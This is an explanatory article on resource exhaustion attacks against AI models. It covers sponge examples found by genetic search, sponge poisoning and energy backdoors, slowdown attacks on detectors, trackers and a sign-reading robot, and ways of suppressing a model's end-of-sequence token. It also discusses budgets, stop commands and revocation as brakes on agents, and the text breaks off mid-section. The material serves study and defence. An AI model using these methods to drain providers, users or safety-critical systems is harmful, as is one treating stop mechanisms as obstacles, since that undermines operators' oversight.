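# Energy, latency and resource exhaustion attacks on AI models, and resource limits as an emergency brake

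## What a model's work costs, and how an input can raise the cost

A resource exhaustion attack on an AI model is an input, or a stream of inputs, designed to make the model use far more energy, time, memory or money than ordinary inputs do. The model's output may still be correct. For example, a translation service may keep translating correctly but take so long on every request that other customers give up. Researchers also call these energy-latency attacks, sponge attacks and slowdown attacks. They first studied them on image classifiers and translation systems, then on chatbots, and now on agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop and act on the results. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify two kinds of victim, the provider who loses capacity and the user who waits longer and pays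 more.

The same facts are useful to people who worry about the agents themselves. If an input can tie up a model, perhaps someone could also tie up an agent that has begun to do harm, or cut off the resources it runs on. Either way, one has to know what a model's work consumes and how much of that an outsider can change.

### Energy and the forward pass

A neural network turns an input into an output by sending it through many layers of arithmetic. One trip through the layers is a forward pass. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sponge Examples*, the paper that gave these attacks one of their names, trace the energy of a pass mainly to two counts: the arithmetic operations and the memory accesses. Memory is the dearer of the two. For their simulation of a specialised chip they assumed 1,950 picojoules to fetch one 32-bit number from main memory and 3.7 picojoules to multiply two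 numbers, so one fetch cost about as much as 500 multiplications. (Those figures belong to an old chip process. The lopsidedness is the thing to remember.)

The total follows from a short relation:

$$E = (P_{\text{static}} + P_{\text{dynamic}}) \times t$$

Static power is the power a chip draws just from being switched on. Dynamic power rises with activity, and $t$ is how long the work takes. An outsider who can only send inputs cannot redesign the chip, but can raise dynamic power with inputs that keep more of it busy and raise $t$ with inputs that keep it busy for longer. Sponge examples act directly on these two terms.

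Running a chip more slowly can increase the total energy it uses. Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*, simulated a chip running a language model and found that a higher clock speed could lower the total energy, because the chip finished sooner and leaked static power for less time. Shumailov and colleagues found on real hardware that when a graphics processor (GPU) throttled itself, the run took so much longer that it used more energy overall.

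An attacker can raise a model's energy use without sending many inputs, because some inputs take more energy than others of the same size. The energy gap is the difference between a model's average and worst-case consumption on inputs of the same size. Engineers widen it when they reduce only the average. For example, some chips skip multiplications by zero, and some networks stop early on easy inputs. An input that produces no zeros and doesn't trigger an early stop gets neither saving. The gap can be much wider in language models because the number of forward passes also varies between requests.

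### Tokens, prefill and decode

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers usually bill by the token. Common words take one token each, and rare words are split into several. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, "athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, the same word with one typing error takes seven, and a string chosen to use many tokens can take 16. All three strings are 16 characters long, so a filter that counts characters would treat them the same.

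The model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads all the prompt's tokens in parallel, and the GPU's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do so. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, with another forward pass for each new token. Each pass does little arithmetic, but the hardware must fetch the model's billions of parameters from memory again. To avoid recomputing the whole conversation at each step, the model keeps intermediate results for every token so far in a store called the KV cache (for "key" and "value", the two sets of numbers it holds). The cache grows with each token read or written.

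Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, measured both phases, reading the prompt and generating the output, on an Nvidia A100 GPU with two small open models. Under vLLM, a popular program for serving models, Llama-3.1 8B took 3.54 seconds and 1,005 joules, or 0.009 joules per token, to read a prompt of about 112,000 tokens, the length of a novel. At that length, generating one output token took about 750 times as much energy as reading one input token. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it took about 850 times as much.

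The ratio would be smaller on a busy service. Ruf and Detyniecki ran one request at a time, but providers process many in a batch and fetch the parameters once for all of them. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues tested 46 models on newer GPUs under production-like conditions and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token to between a third and a fifth. Decode still accounted for most of the energy, as it did in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), where the energy of a request rose almost linearly, by about 1.72 joules for each token generated. An attacker can therefore waste much more energy by causing a long answer than by sending a long question.

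Long answers also increase energy use through memory. Each request's KV cache takes up room on the GPU, and when the caches are large, fewer requests fit in a batch. Chung and colleagues show this with Qwen 3 32B on two ordinary tasks, neither involving an attack. In casual conversation, the model wrote 627 tokens on average, the GPU could hold 512 requests at once, and a response used 95 joules. On problems that called for step-by-step reasoning, it wrote 7,035 tokens, only 128 requests fit, and a response used 2,192 joules. The reasoning responses were about 11 times as long but used 23 times as much energy.

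### Why the length of an answer is unknown in advance

A model ends its output by producing a special end-of-sequence token. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including this one, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The output stops when the software picks the end-of-sequence token or when the output reaches a limit the operator has set.

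Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, put this in the language of probability. Let $p_t$ be the chance that the answer stops at step $t$, given that it has got that far. The chance that it is still running when it reaches step $t$ is then

$$S_t = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{t-1})$$

Small changes in $p$ have large effects. For example, if the chance of stopping is 1% at every step, fewer than one in a hundred answers continue past 500 tokens. If the chance is 0.1%, about 60 in a hundred do.

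A real model's chance of stopping varies during an answer. Shi and colleagues ran 300 prompts from a collection of user chats through Qwen3-32B 200 times each, and found that the chance of stopping climbs over hundreds of steps as an answer nears a natural close. The lengths of repeated answers to one prompt typically varied by about 15% around their mean, which limits the accuracy of any forecast made from the prompt alone. One prompt produced a runaway answer that no such forecast could have caught. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) also treats length as a random quantity but fits a distribution with a heavier tail, in which very long answers are more likely. The difference matters to people who plan capacity, but less to an attacker, who will look for prompts that produce very long answers instead of drawing prompts at random.

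A model's internal activations contain some information about how much it has left to write. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple readout of those activations, to estimate the remaining length, and it beat statistical baselines. When the model wrote "Wait" and backtracked in its reasoning, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with school mathematics problems, pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found made the answers longer. So length depends partly on an internal state that can change in the middle of an answer, and an attacker could try to manipulate that state.

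An agent adds another open-ended loop around this one. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the host, assembles each prompt, carries out the tool calls that the text requests, and puts the results into the next prompt. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools and data, uses "host" for the application that initiates the connections. Nobody knows beforehand how many tokens a step will take or how many steps a task will need, but the host can count both and stop before making the next call, whatever the model has written.

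### Availability, and two older attacks on it

Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (the service is there when its users expect it). Research on attacks against machine learning has mostly concerned integrity, as when an attacker changes a few pixels so that the model mistakes one object for another. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists energy-latency attacks as a violation of availability. But its index has the entry only under predictive AI, such as classifiers, which already looks dated because it omits generative AI, where the length of the output is not fixed in advance.

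Attacks of this kind predate AI models. In *The Resurrecting Duckling*, Stajano and Anderson (1999) considered small, battery-powered wireless devices, such as a thermometer that sleeps most of the time to save power. A malicious user can keep it awake by repeatedly making legitimate requests for the temperature. Stajano and Anderson called this "sleep deprivation torture" and judged it much more powerful than tying up a processor, because once the battery is flat, the attacker can leave and the device stays disabled. A server in a data centre has no battery to drain and recovers when the requests stop, but its operator still has to pay for the work it did. Attacks that run up the victim's bill, whether or not the service goes down, are therefore called "denial of wallet".

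Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an attacker can choose inputs that push a program from its average case to its worst. They attacked the hash table, a structure that programs use to find stored items quickly. It computes a number from each item and files the item in the bucket with that number. Normally the items spread out, and inserting $n$ of them takes work proportional to $n$. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program must compare each new item with all the earlier ones, and the work grows with $n^2$. This practically never happens by chance, but Crosby and Wallach computed some 90,000 short strings that collided in one version of the programming language Perl. That version took 6,506 seconds to load them, while a neighbouring version, which computed its numbers differently, took under two. They also attacked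 Bro, a program that watches networks for intruders, and needed less bandwidth than a dial-up modem uses to make it drop 71% of its traffic.

Some programmers had anticipated this attack. One DNS server stopped any lookup after checking 100 entries in a bucket and treated the item as missing. Such a cap requires almost no computation, but a size limit on a table in Linux did not prevent a similar attack, so the limit has to be the right size and in the right place.

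Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, describe the hash-table attack as the closest classical analogue of latency attacks on neural networks. A typical denial-of-service attack overwhelms a system with a large volume of traffic, so operators limit the number and size of requests from each sender. A single request of ordinary size can pass both checks and still trigger an extraordinary amount of computation.

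### What the attacker knows, and how to state the damage

Attacks differ in how close the attacker gets to the model. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- White-box: the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate which inputs will be expensive.
- Black-box: the attacker knows nothing of the inside but can send queries and time the answers, or measure the energy, and so can search by trial and error.
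- Blind: the attacker cannot query the target at all, and has to hope that inputs found on some other model will work on this one.

Anyone can have white-box access to a model whose parameters are public, while a paying customer of a closed service has black-box access. Someone who plants text on a web page, hoping a stranger's agent will read it, often knows nothing about the agent's model. White-box results are weak evidence of what such an attacker can do, because an input tuned to one model may have much less effect on another.

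To say how bad an attack is, researchers divide the cost of the attacked run by the cost of a normal one. Gu and colleagues define this amplification factor for an input $x$ and a measure $M$, which may be energy, time or tokens, as

$$AF_M(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\text{median of } M \text{ over comparable harmless inputs}}$$

To be comparable, the harmless inputs should run on the same model and hardware with the same settings, and match the attack in task and input length. They must not be selected by anything the attack changes, such as output length, because the attack would then affect the baseline its cost is divided by.

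How much an attack appears to raise energy use depends heavily on the baseline, as a result from Shumailov and colleagues shows. On a language task with inputs of 50 characters, their GPU used about 6.0 joules on natural text and 159.9 on their sponge example, or 26.6 times as much. It used 81.0 joules on strings of random characters, which the model splits into many tokens, so the sponge example used only about twice as much energy as those. The factor of 26.6 is more relevant to an operator whose customers write ordinary sentences. The factor of 2 better shows what the attacker gained from an elaborate search, because random characters produce about half the effect without any search. The result also depends on what is measured, since the same sponge example took 20.6 times as long to run as natural text.

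The factor also leaves out the work of preparing the attack. Crosby and Wallach used about an hour of computing to find strings that took a server almost two hours to process, and they could send the same strings again without repeating that work. Gu and colleagues rightly criticize most papers for reporting only the victim's resource use.

### Raising demand, lowering supply, stopping

An exhaustion attack gives the machine more work to do. A resource limit, enforced from outside the model, caps the tokens, money, time, calls or compute available for that work. A stop command ends the run regardless of how much work or budget remains. Revocation, which withdraws the credentials or access an agent needs to act, is like a stop command in that it takes effect when somebody decides it should, rather than when a budget runs out.

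Strangers could drain the battery of the thermometer that Stajano and Anderson described in 1999 by sending it requests. They proposed reserving a guaranteed share of the battery for the device's main job, regardless of how many requests arrived. For an owner who had lost the key, they suggested that the manufacturer might hold a master password that could make the device erase its tie to the current owner and start afresh. Using the master password is clearly different from draining the battery, although both would stop what the thermometer was doing.

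The confusion is easier with agents, because an overloaded agent, one that has spent its budget and one that somebody has shut down can all look the same from outside, since none of them responds. But the overloaded agent is still running, holds its credentials and may finish its next action late. The agent under a budget was free to act until the budget ran out. Only the stop command takes effect at a moment someone chose for reasons unrelated to consumption. In terms of the energy relation, the attack increases the activity or the time, the limit caps one of the quantities, and the stop command ends the running time, however much the agent has used.

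It is unclear whether attackers who increase resource use seriously threaten AI services, even when the increase is large, because a service with spare capacity and sensible limits may be able to absorb a request that uses 20 times the normal amount. The other question is whether an operator, or anyone else, can stop a misbehaving agent in time by cutting its resources or deliberately overloading it.

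## Sponge examples in classifiers, translators and perception systems

Shumailov and colleagues traced the energy gap to two sources: the zeros that some hardware skips, and the number of tokens that a model reads and writes. In their experiments, attacks that reduced the number of zeros raised the energy use of image classifiers by a few per cent, while attacks that increased the number of tokens multiplied the energy use of translation models by up to 41. Researchers trying to slow down vision systems have since looked for parts where the amount of computation can grow as it does in translation.

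### Zeros and tokens

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. In many image models, these numbers first go through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so designers of accelerators (chips specialised for neural networks) let the chip skip these multiplications. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites an early accelerator that halved energy use by skipping them, after its designers found that they made up 44% of a network's operations. An input that lowers the network's activation sparsity, the share of activations that are zero, reduces this saving.

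Gu and colleagues point out that GPUs generally don't skip scattered zeros. Sparsity therefore matters mainly on phones, sensors and other devices with specialised chips.

Longer inputs and outputs require more computation on any hardware. As in the previous section's example, 16 characters can make 4 tokens or 16. In a translation model, each step of the output depends on all the input tokens and on the output so far. Shumailov and colleagues estimate that computation grows with the product of the input and output lengths. By that estimate, an attacker who quadruples the input tokens and gets ten times as many output tokens increases the computation fortyfold, with an input sentence that looks no longer than before.

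### Searching for expensive inputs

Shumailov and colleagues mostly used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates breeding. It starts with a pool of random sentences or images, say 1,000 of them, and scores each one by how much work it makes the model do. The highest-scoring 10% become parents. To make a new sentence, the program joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, and to make a new image, it mixes the pixels of two parents at random. It then changes a few words or pixels, scores the new pool and repeats. A white-box attacker scores inputs by the calculated number of operations, while a black-box attacker uses measured energy or response time. Response time was the noisier measure, but inputs selected for slowness on a GPU also raised energy use on a simulated accelerator.

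For images, a white-box attacker can use gradients, which give the direction in which to change each pixel. Shumailov and colleagues minimised

$$-\sum_{l} \lVert a_l \rVert_2$$

where $a_l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ and $\lVert a_l \rVert_2$ is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of squares. Because of the minus sign, minimising this makes the activations as large as possible in all layers at once, in the hope that fewer of them will be zero. The method doesn't work on text, where there is no such thing as changing a word by a tiny amount.

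### What the attacks did to language models

The table gives the GPU energy per input for white-box attacks on several language tasks. The number in brackets is how many times more energy the attack used than natural text of the same length.

| Task and input length | Natural text | Random characters | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar, 15 characters | 2.9 J | 3.0 J (1.06×) | 3.2 J (1.11×) |
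| Judging grammar, 50 characters | 3.4 J | 6.3 J (1.86×) | 7.0 J (2.06×) |
| Resolving pronouns, 50 characters | 6.0 J | 81.0 J (13.5×) | 159.9 J (26.6×) |
| English to French, 15 characters | 9.5 J | 25.8 J (2.7×) | 41.0 J (4.3×) |
| English to German (2016 model), 15 characters | 8.6 J | 13.3 J (1.6×) | 238.7 J (27.8×) |
| English to German (2018 model), 15 characters | 28.4 J | 38.5 J (1.4×) | 874.9 J (30.8×) |
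| English to Russian, 15 characters | 33.2 J | 91.5 J (2.8×) | 876.9 J (26.4×) |

On the short grammar inputs, the attack had almost no effect, and the GPU took no longer than usual. The pronoun task was much more vulnerable, but random characters alone produced half the effect. The search made a larger difference in translation. Random characters multiplied the energy use of the English-German models by about 1.5, while sponge examples multiplied it by about 30, because the search found inputs that contained many tokens and also led to longer translations.

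(Readers may come across a larger range. The abstract of the paper's first version, from 2020, gave an increase of 10 to 200 times. The revised version of 2021 has 30 times for language models.)

Sponge examples were far less effective in a blind attack, in which the attacker reuses inputs made for a different model. Examples evolved on one English-German model raised its GPU energy use by a factor of 41. Sent unchanged to three other translation models, they raised energy use and time by factors of 1.6 to 3.3, depending on the model and the hardware. Random characters were almost as effective. On the GPU, the transferred examples raised the three models' energy use by factors of 2.8, 1.8 and 2.7, while random characters, in a separate experiment, raised it by factors of 2.7, 1.4 and 2.8.

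The paper's best-known result is an attack on Microsoft's Azure translator, a commercial service. Shumailov and colleagues knew nothing about the underlying model. They evolved a pool of 500 strings, each 50 characters long, for 50 rounds, guided only by response time, and ran the search four times. Natural text took 1 ms on average, while the slowest sponge examples took about 6 seconds. Azure translated some of these into text thousands of characters long, with confidence scores above 0.9.

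The factor of 6,000 is the ratio of the slowest response the search found to an average ordinary one. That baseline is suspiciously fast. On the researchers' own GPU, open translation models took between 53 and 253 ms for natural text, and 6 seconds is roughly 24 to 113 times as long. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that Azure stored earlier translations and reused them. If it did so for ordinary sentences too, part of the 6,000 reflects the time saved by looking up a translation instead of computing it. Still, 6 seconds is a very long time for 50 characters. Whether other customers would have noticed is unknown, because the researchers deliberately sent one request at a time. They reported the problem to Microsoft.

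These numbers are out of date, because the models were tiny by current standards and ran on a GeForce 1080 Ti that processed inputs one at a time, not in batches. The mechanism still applies to current models, which also generate text until they produce an end-of-sequence token.

### Why image classifiers lost so little

Image-classification software crops or scales every picture to the same size, and the network produces a label in a single pass, with no output loop to prolong. An attacker can therefore raise energy use only by reducing the number of zero values, which the hardware skips. Shumailov and colleagues tried both searches on seven standard classifiers with a simulated accelerator and raised the energy by 1 to 3% over natural photographs. On ResNet-18, a small and widely studied classifier, a photograph took 51.7 millijoules on average and the best sponge examples took 53.4.

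Sponge images can also add little to a classifier's energy use. On ResNet-18, a photograph already used 87% of the energy the chip would need if it skipped nothing, so even an image that produced no zeros could use at most 15% more. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), a paper on defending object detectors, gives the same explanation, that the activations are already non-zero for most images. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, te Lintelo and colleagues increased energy use by at most about 3% on the classifiers they tested and could not reproduce the original vision results.

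Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, had more luck. They reproduced the share of non-zero activations closely and then worked out what the searches had been doing. The expensive images all had large flat areas of a single colour. A convolution, the basic operation of these networks, responds to patterns, so a picture without patterns gives responses crowded closely around zero. The next step, batch normalisation, rescales the responses in each channel and shifts them by an amount fixed in training. A response $x$ ends up positive, and so survives ReLU, if it exceeds the threshold

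$$\theta = \hat\mu - \frac{\beta\sqrt{\hat\sigma + \epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and variance recorded in training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Müller and Quiring calculated $\theta$ for common networks and found that it is negative more often than not. When it is slightly negative, a narrow crowd of responses around zero lies entirely above it and nothing becomes zero. A busy picture spreads its responses widely, and many of them fall below the threshold.

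This finding made a search unnecessary. They created almost blank images by drawing every pixel from a narrow random distribution around one shade. On ResNet-18, 71% of the activations after ReLU were then non-zero, against 67% for the sponge examples from either search and 59% for photographs. On three larger DenseNet networks, the blank images produced slightly fewer non-zero activations than the best images found by search. Random noise, which takes language models a lot of computation to process, produced fewer non-zero activations than photographs on ResNet-18. An attacker can therefore make a sponge image without a search or any access to the model, but the gain is only those few per cent.

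Classifiers are more exposed when their designers let the amount of computation vary. A multi-exit network, for example, can answer after an early layer when it is confident. DeepSloth, one of the attacks in Gu and colleagues' survey, adds small changes to an image so that the network never becomes confident early. It eliminated 90 to 100% of the benefit of the early exits. In a test on a network split between a small device for easy images and the cloud for the rest, it sent at least 96% of the images to the cloud. The average response time rose to about 11 ms on two collections of images, from 0.5 ms on one and 7.4 ms on the other. The final times were similar because the attack can at most make the network do its full work. The attack also ruined the accuracy, so an operator who checked the answers would have noticed. Energy use can rise sharply when an adaptive network normally saves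 a lot of computation. EREBA, a black-box method for testing such networks, found inputs that raised it by up to 2,000%.

### Training the slowness in

Someone who supplies the model, rather than the input, can make every input expensive. Cinà and colleagues call this sponge poisoning. In their main scenario, a company pays an outside firm to train a classifier, checks its accuracy and puts it into service. Another opening is federated learning, in which many participants compute updates to a shared model and one of them may be malicious. The attacker trains the model's parameters $w$ to minimise

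$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training error on the full dataset $D$, $E$ is an estimate of the energy used on the part $P$ that the attacker controls, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to energy. A model with a low total is accurate but wastes energy, so a company that tests only for accuracy will accept it.

The choice of $E$ turned out to be decisive. Cinà and colleagues first used the vector length from the gradient search above, and it failed. On photographs of faces, the accuracy of VGG16, a large classifier, fell from 77% to below 30%, and the energy went down by about a quarter. The vector length rewards large activations, and a few huge ones score as well as many small ones, but a chip that skips zeros cares only how many there are. So they counted the non-zero activations instead, with an approximation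 smooth enough to train on:

$$\hat\ell_0(a_l) = \sum_j \frac{a_{l,j}^2}{a_{l,j}^2 + \sigma}$$

A zero activation contributes nothing to the sum. With $\sigma$ at 0.0001, an activation of 0.1 already contributes 0.99, almost a full count.

With this measure, the poisoned VGG16 used 98% of the energy a chip would use if it skipped no operations, compared with 63% for the clean model. The poisoned model therefore used 1.57 times as much energy, and its accuracy rose slightly, to about 80%. On other images, the strongest settings raised the same classifiers' energy use to between 1.23 and 1.35 times the clean level. Whether the attacker controlled 5% or 15% of the training updates made almost no difference. The victim can undo the effect by training further with the sign of the energy term reversed, but a company that outsourced training because of its cost may not want to pay for more.

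All these figures come from the accelerator simulator that Shumailov and colleagues had written. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, took the method to phones, with two generations of MobileNet, a classifier small enough to run on them. They concluded that phones with newer AI accelerators may be more vulnerable than older phones without them. That sounds odd until one looks at what the accelerators gain from zeros. Wang and colleagues cite figures for Samsung's Exynos 9820, whose accelerator performs 11.5 trillion operations per joule when three quarters of a network's weights are zero and 3.6 trillion when none are. (Poisoning changes activations rather than weights, so an attacker could not count on that whole difference.)

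An attacker can also edit a finished model. In SkipSponge, te Lintelo and colleagues altered a model's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. Gu and colleagues report that this attack needed less than 1% of the training data and raised energy use by 1.4 to 13.1%, depending on the model and dataset. It raises energy use less than poisoning does, but the edited model stays closer to the original, and the usual methods of cleaning a tampered model did not undo the attack unless the defender adapted them to look for altered biases. To make their attack harder to notice, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues built a backdoor that raises energy use only on images containing a trigger.

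### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks are an extreme case of skipping zeros. Their neurons send short pulses, and the chips built for them use almost no energy between pulses. This suits battery-powered sensors that are always on. It also makes their energy use roughly proportional to the number of pulses, which depends on the input.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, attacked three spiking neural networks, which recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. They measured the work in synaptic operations, one for each connection that a spike travels along. Inputs tailored to each recording raised the work by factors of 1.5, 1.6 and 2.6 on the three networks, while at least 98% of the predictions stayed the same. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound, because the attacker would have to run a long optimisation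 between the sensor and the network for every input.

They consider the realistic threat to be a fixed pattern added to everything the sensor records. A lamp in front of the camera or a tampered sensor driver could produce one. With full knowledge of the network, the pattern took about a minute to compute, and it increased the work by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24. It also changed between 9 and 27% of the predictions, so somebody might notice the attack before the battery ran down.

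For the gesture network, running once a second on Intel's Loihi chip, Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimate that the attack would use an extra 70 joules a day, or about 7 watt-hours a year, which is roughly half the charge of a phone battery. The estimate uses the published energy per operation, not measurements on the chip, and leaves out static power. The damage is clearer in terms of battery life, since the network's share of the battery would run out about 8% sooner. The result may not hold for other designs. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey of security on such chips, notes that the effect of extra pulses depends on how the network encodes its input, how easily its neurons fire and how long it processes input before giving a result, and that settings that enforce sparse activity may weaken the attack.

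### When a late answer does the harm

In a moving vehicle, delay can cause harm well before the extra energy use becomes a problem. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second, so a correct detection that arrives a second late may be no more useful than a missed one.

Systems that find cars and pedestrians in camera images have a stage whose workload depends on the image. The detector first proposes a large number of boxes, many of them around the same object. Non-maximum suppression then compares the overlapping boxes and keeps the best one for each object. In common implementations, its work grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. *Overload* (2023) notes that researchers had paid little attention to the time this step takes because it is negligible for clean images on fast GPUs, but it is significant on the small computers inside devices.

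Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, targeted the clean-up step after an attempt to make the detector's forward pass use more resources had failed. They computed one pattern of pixel changes that works on any frame and fills it with phantom objects. These overload the clean-up while the detector still reports the real objects. *Overload* made the search for such patterns more effective and reported up to ten times the normal processing time for a single image.

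A large increase in boxes can produce only a modest delay, because the clean-up is only part of the work. In Groundswell, a similar attack described by Gu and colleagues, the number of candidate boxes rose from 101 to about 19,000, a 188-fold increase, but the time for the whole frame rose from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, or 2.7 times. At that strength the detector also lost 82% of the real objects, so the attack had become an ordinary attack on accuracy. A weaker version kept 64% of the real objects and took 24 ms, within the paper's 30 ms limit per frame.

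An independent re-test cast further doubt on these attacks. Monteuuis and colleagues used their test framework, EVADE, to run four published attacks of this type against 15 models of the YOLO family, the most widely used detectors. The attacks did not carry over from one YOLO version or size to another, and the fixed patterns failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road traffic. From timings of the clean-up on seven hardware platforms, they calculated that no attack could delay it by 100 ms on a GPU. On an ordinary processor, the worst case was 2 seconds for YOLOv5, which passes up to 25,000 boxes to the clean-up, and under half a second for YOLOv8, which passes at most 8,000. The test covered only one family of detectors and left out an attack with a claimed delay of up to 8.1 seconds because its code is not public. Even so, any report of a tenfold slowdown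 in an object detector should include the detector, chip and settings used.

Later attacks target the next stage, object tracking. A car's tracker estimates where objects are going by matching the boxes in each new frame with the objects it is already tracking. For $T$ tracked objects and $D$ new boxes, it compares up to $T \times D$ pairs and then looks for the best overall matching, which can take work proportional to the cube of the larger number. The tracker also keeps objects in memory for a while after they disappear, so phantom objects from one frame add to the work in the next.

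SlowTrack, an attack on the tracker, multiplied the tracking time by 454 on average and the time of the whole camera system by 28. In a driving simulator, about 95% of the attacked cars crashed, against about 30% under earlier attacks. In a later measurement on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots, the tracker held 1,678 objects in memory on average instead of 20, and its time per frame rose from 3.3 to 140 ms. The tracking also became useless, with a standard quality score falling from 57 to 1. It is therefore unclear how many of the simulated crashes came from the delay and how many from the failed tracking.

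Newer detectors learn to propose one box per object, so they need no non-maximum suppression and do the same amount of work for every frame. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether this design prevents latency attacks. Their attack raises the detector's confidence in as many boxes as possible. It also rewards boxes that lie far apart, because phantom objects close together may merge into one track instead of giving the tracker several to follow. They attacked three such detectors on recorded street scenes and timed both the detectors and the tracker on a Jetson. The detectors took between 0.99 and 1.01 times their normal time, so the new design does remove the old weakness in the detector, but the attack still slowed the tracker.

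The effect was small, however, as long as the changes to the image stayed invisible. With each colour value altered by at most 8 of 255 levels, a fixed pattern made the whole system take 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with ByteTrack, a common tracker, and no frame missed its 33 ms deadline. In a stress test with 32 levels, ByteTrack missed 62% of its deadlines behind one of the detectors, and another tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed all of them. The attacker in these tests also had complete knowledge of the detector and altered the digital image directly.

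Altering what a camera sees is more difficult, but SlowPerception does it by projecting a pattern into the scene. It reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds and collisions in 97% of simulated runs. CP-FREEZER instead attacks cars that share what they see by radio. It sends messages that make combining the different views take more computation, and it delayed each frame by more than 3 seconds on a real vehicle testbed. Researchers have also slowed a detector by up to 20 times without changing its input, by flipping 31 bits in memory that affect the clean-up step.

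### Robots that read signs

Some robots now decide what to do next using a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. Like the translators, these models produce output of varying length, so the time they take also varies. Han, Wu and Chen (2026) showed in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* that an attacker can exploit this with a readable sign in the camera's view, without access to the model or its instructions. The model reads the sign as part of the scene, starts to reason about it and takes longer to reach a decision, though the decision may still be correct.

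Han and colleagues searched for effective signs with a genetic algorithm that recombined parts of sentences. Measuring the full response time for every candidate would have been slow, because the effective ones cause long answers. They had found that certain words early in an answer predict a long one, so they let the model write only 32 tokens and scored the words in them. The scores agreed well with the full response times (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

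Han and colleagues ran the search on one open model, Gemma3-27B, and tested the four best signs on 3,000 new road images with that model and two others, Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL. All four signs slowed all three models, by factors of 1.15 to 6.96. Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, which were not used in the search, slowed by factors of 1.15 to 3.11, no more than the old translators did under a blind attack. Han and colleagues also printed a sign on A3 paper and stood it about two metres from the camera of a small, stationary robotic vehicle in an office. Kimi-VL took 4.74 times as long as without the sign, and the other two models took about twice as long.

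A sign with random text had no effect on response time (0.97 to 1.04 times), so writing alone doesn't cause the delay. Most attacks written for text-only models also had little effect, though some slowed Gemma3 by 2.4 to 3.8 times. In this comparison, on 100 images, one optimised sign slowed Gemma3 by 16.75 times, more than any sign did over the 3,000 images. The slowdown evidently depends heavily on the scene, and a few very long answers can dominate an average.

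In one example from the study, a model shown a sign of random text took 8.2 seconds and 115 tokens to decide that the vehicle should drive on. With an optimised sign, it took 47.7 seconds and 714 tokens, going back and forth between the situation on the sign and the one in the picture. A system that needs 8 seconds for this decision is already too slow to steer a car in traffic, so for now the attack threatens slower decisions, such as which task a robot should do next. Nobody has yet measured what the delay does to a robot in motion. The operator's token limit caps the delay, and in the search for optimised signs, at least one sign kept Gemma3 writing until it reached that limit.

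## Keeping a language model from stopping

A language model keeps writing until the software picks the end-of-sequence token or the answer reaches a length cap. An attacker who makes that token unlikely can lengthen the answer, the part of the request that takes the most computation, with a prompt that may be only a few words long.

### How rarely a model has to stop

Suppose the chance of stopping is the same number, $p$, at every step. The model then reaches step $t$ with probability $(1-p)^{t-1}$, and adding up these probabilities gives the expected length:

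$$E[N] = 1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{p}$$

With $p = 0.005$, answers average 200 tokens, and with $p = 0.0001$ they average 10,000, or 50 times as many.

A cap of $B$ tokens cuts the sum short:

$$E[N_B] = \frac{1-(1-p)^B}{p}$$

With $p = 0.0001$, a cap of 16,384 tokens cuts the average length from 10,000 tokens to about 8,060, and a cap of 4,096 cuts it to about 3,360. Once $p$ is well below $1/B$, most answers hit the cap and a better attack adds almost no length. Reported lengths therefore depend heavily on the cap. If ordinary answers have 200 tokens and the cap is 4,096, no attack can make them more than about 20 times as long.

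Real stopping probabilities rise and fall during an answer, so these formulas only give a sense of scale. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, describe what determines the probability at a given step:

$$\log p_t = \Delta_t - H_t$$

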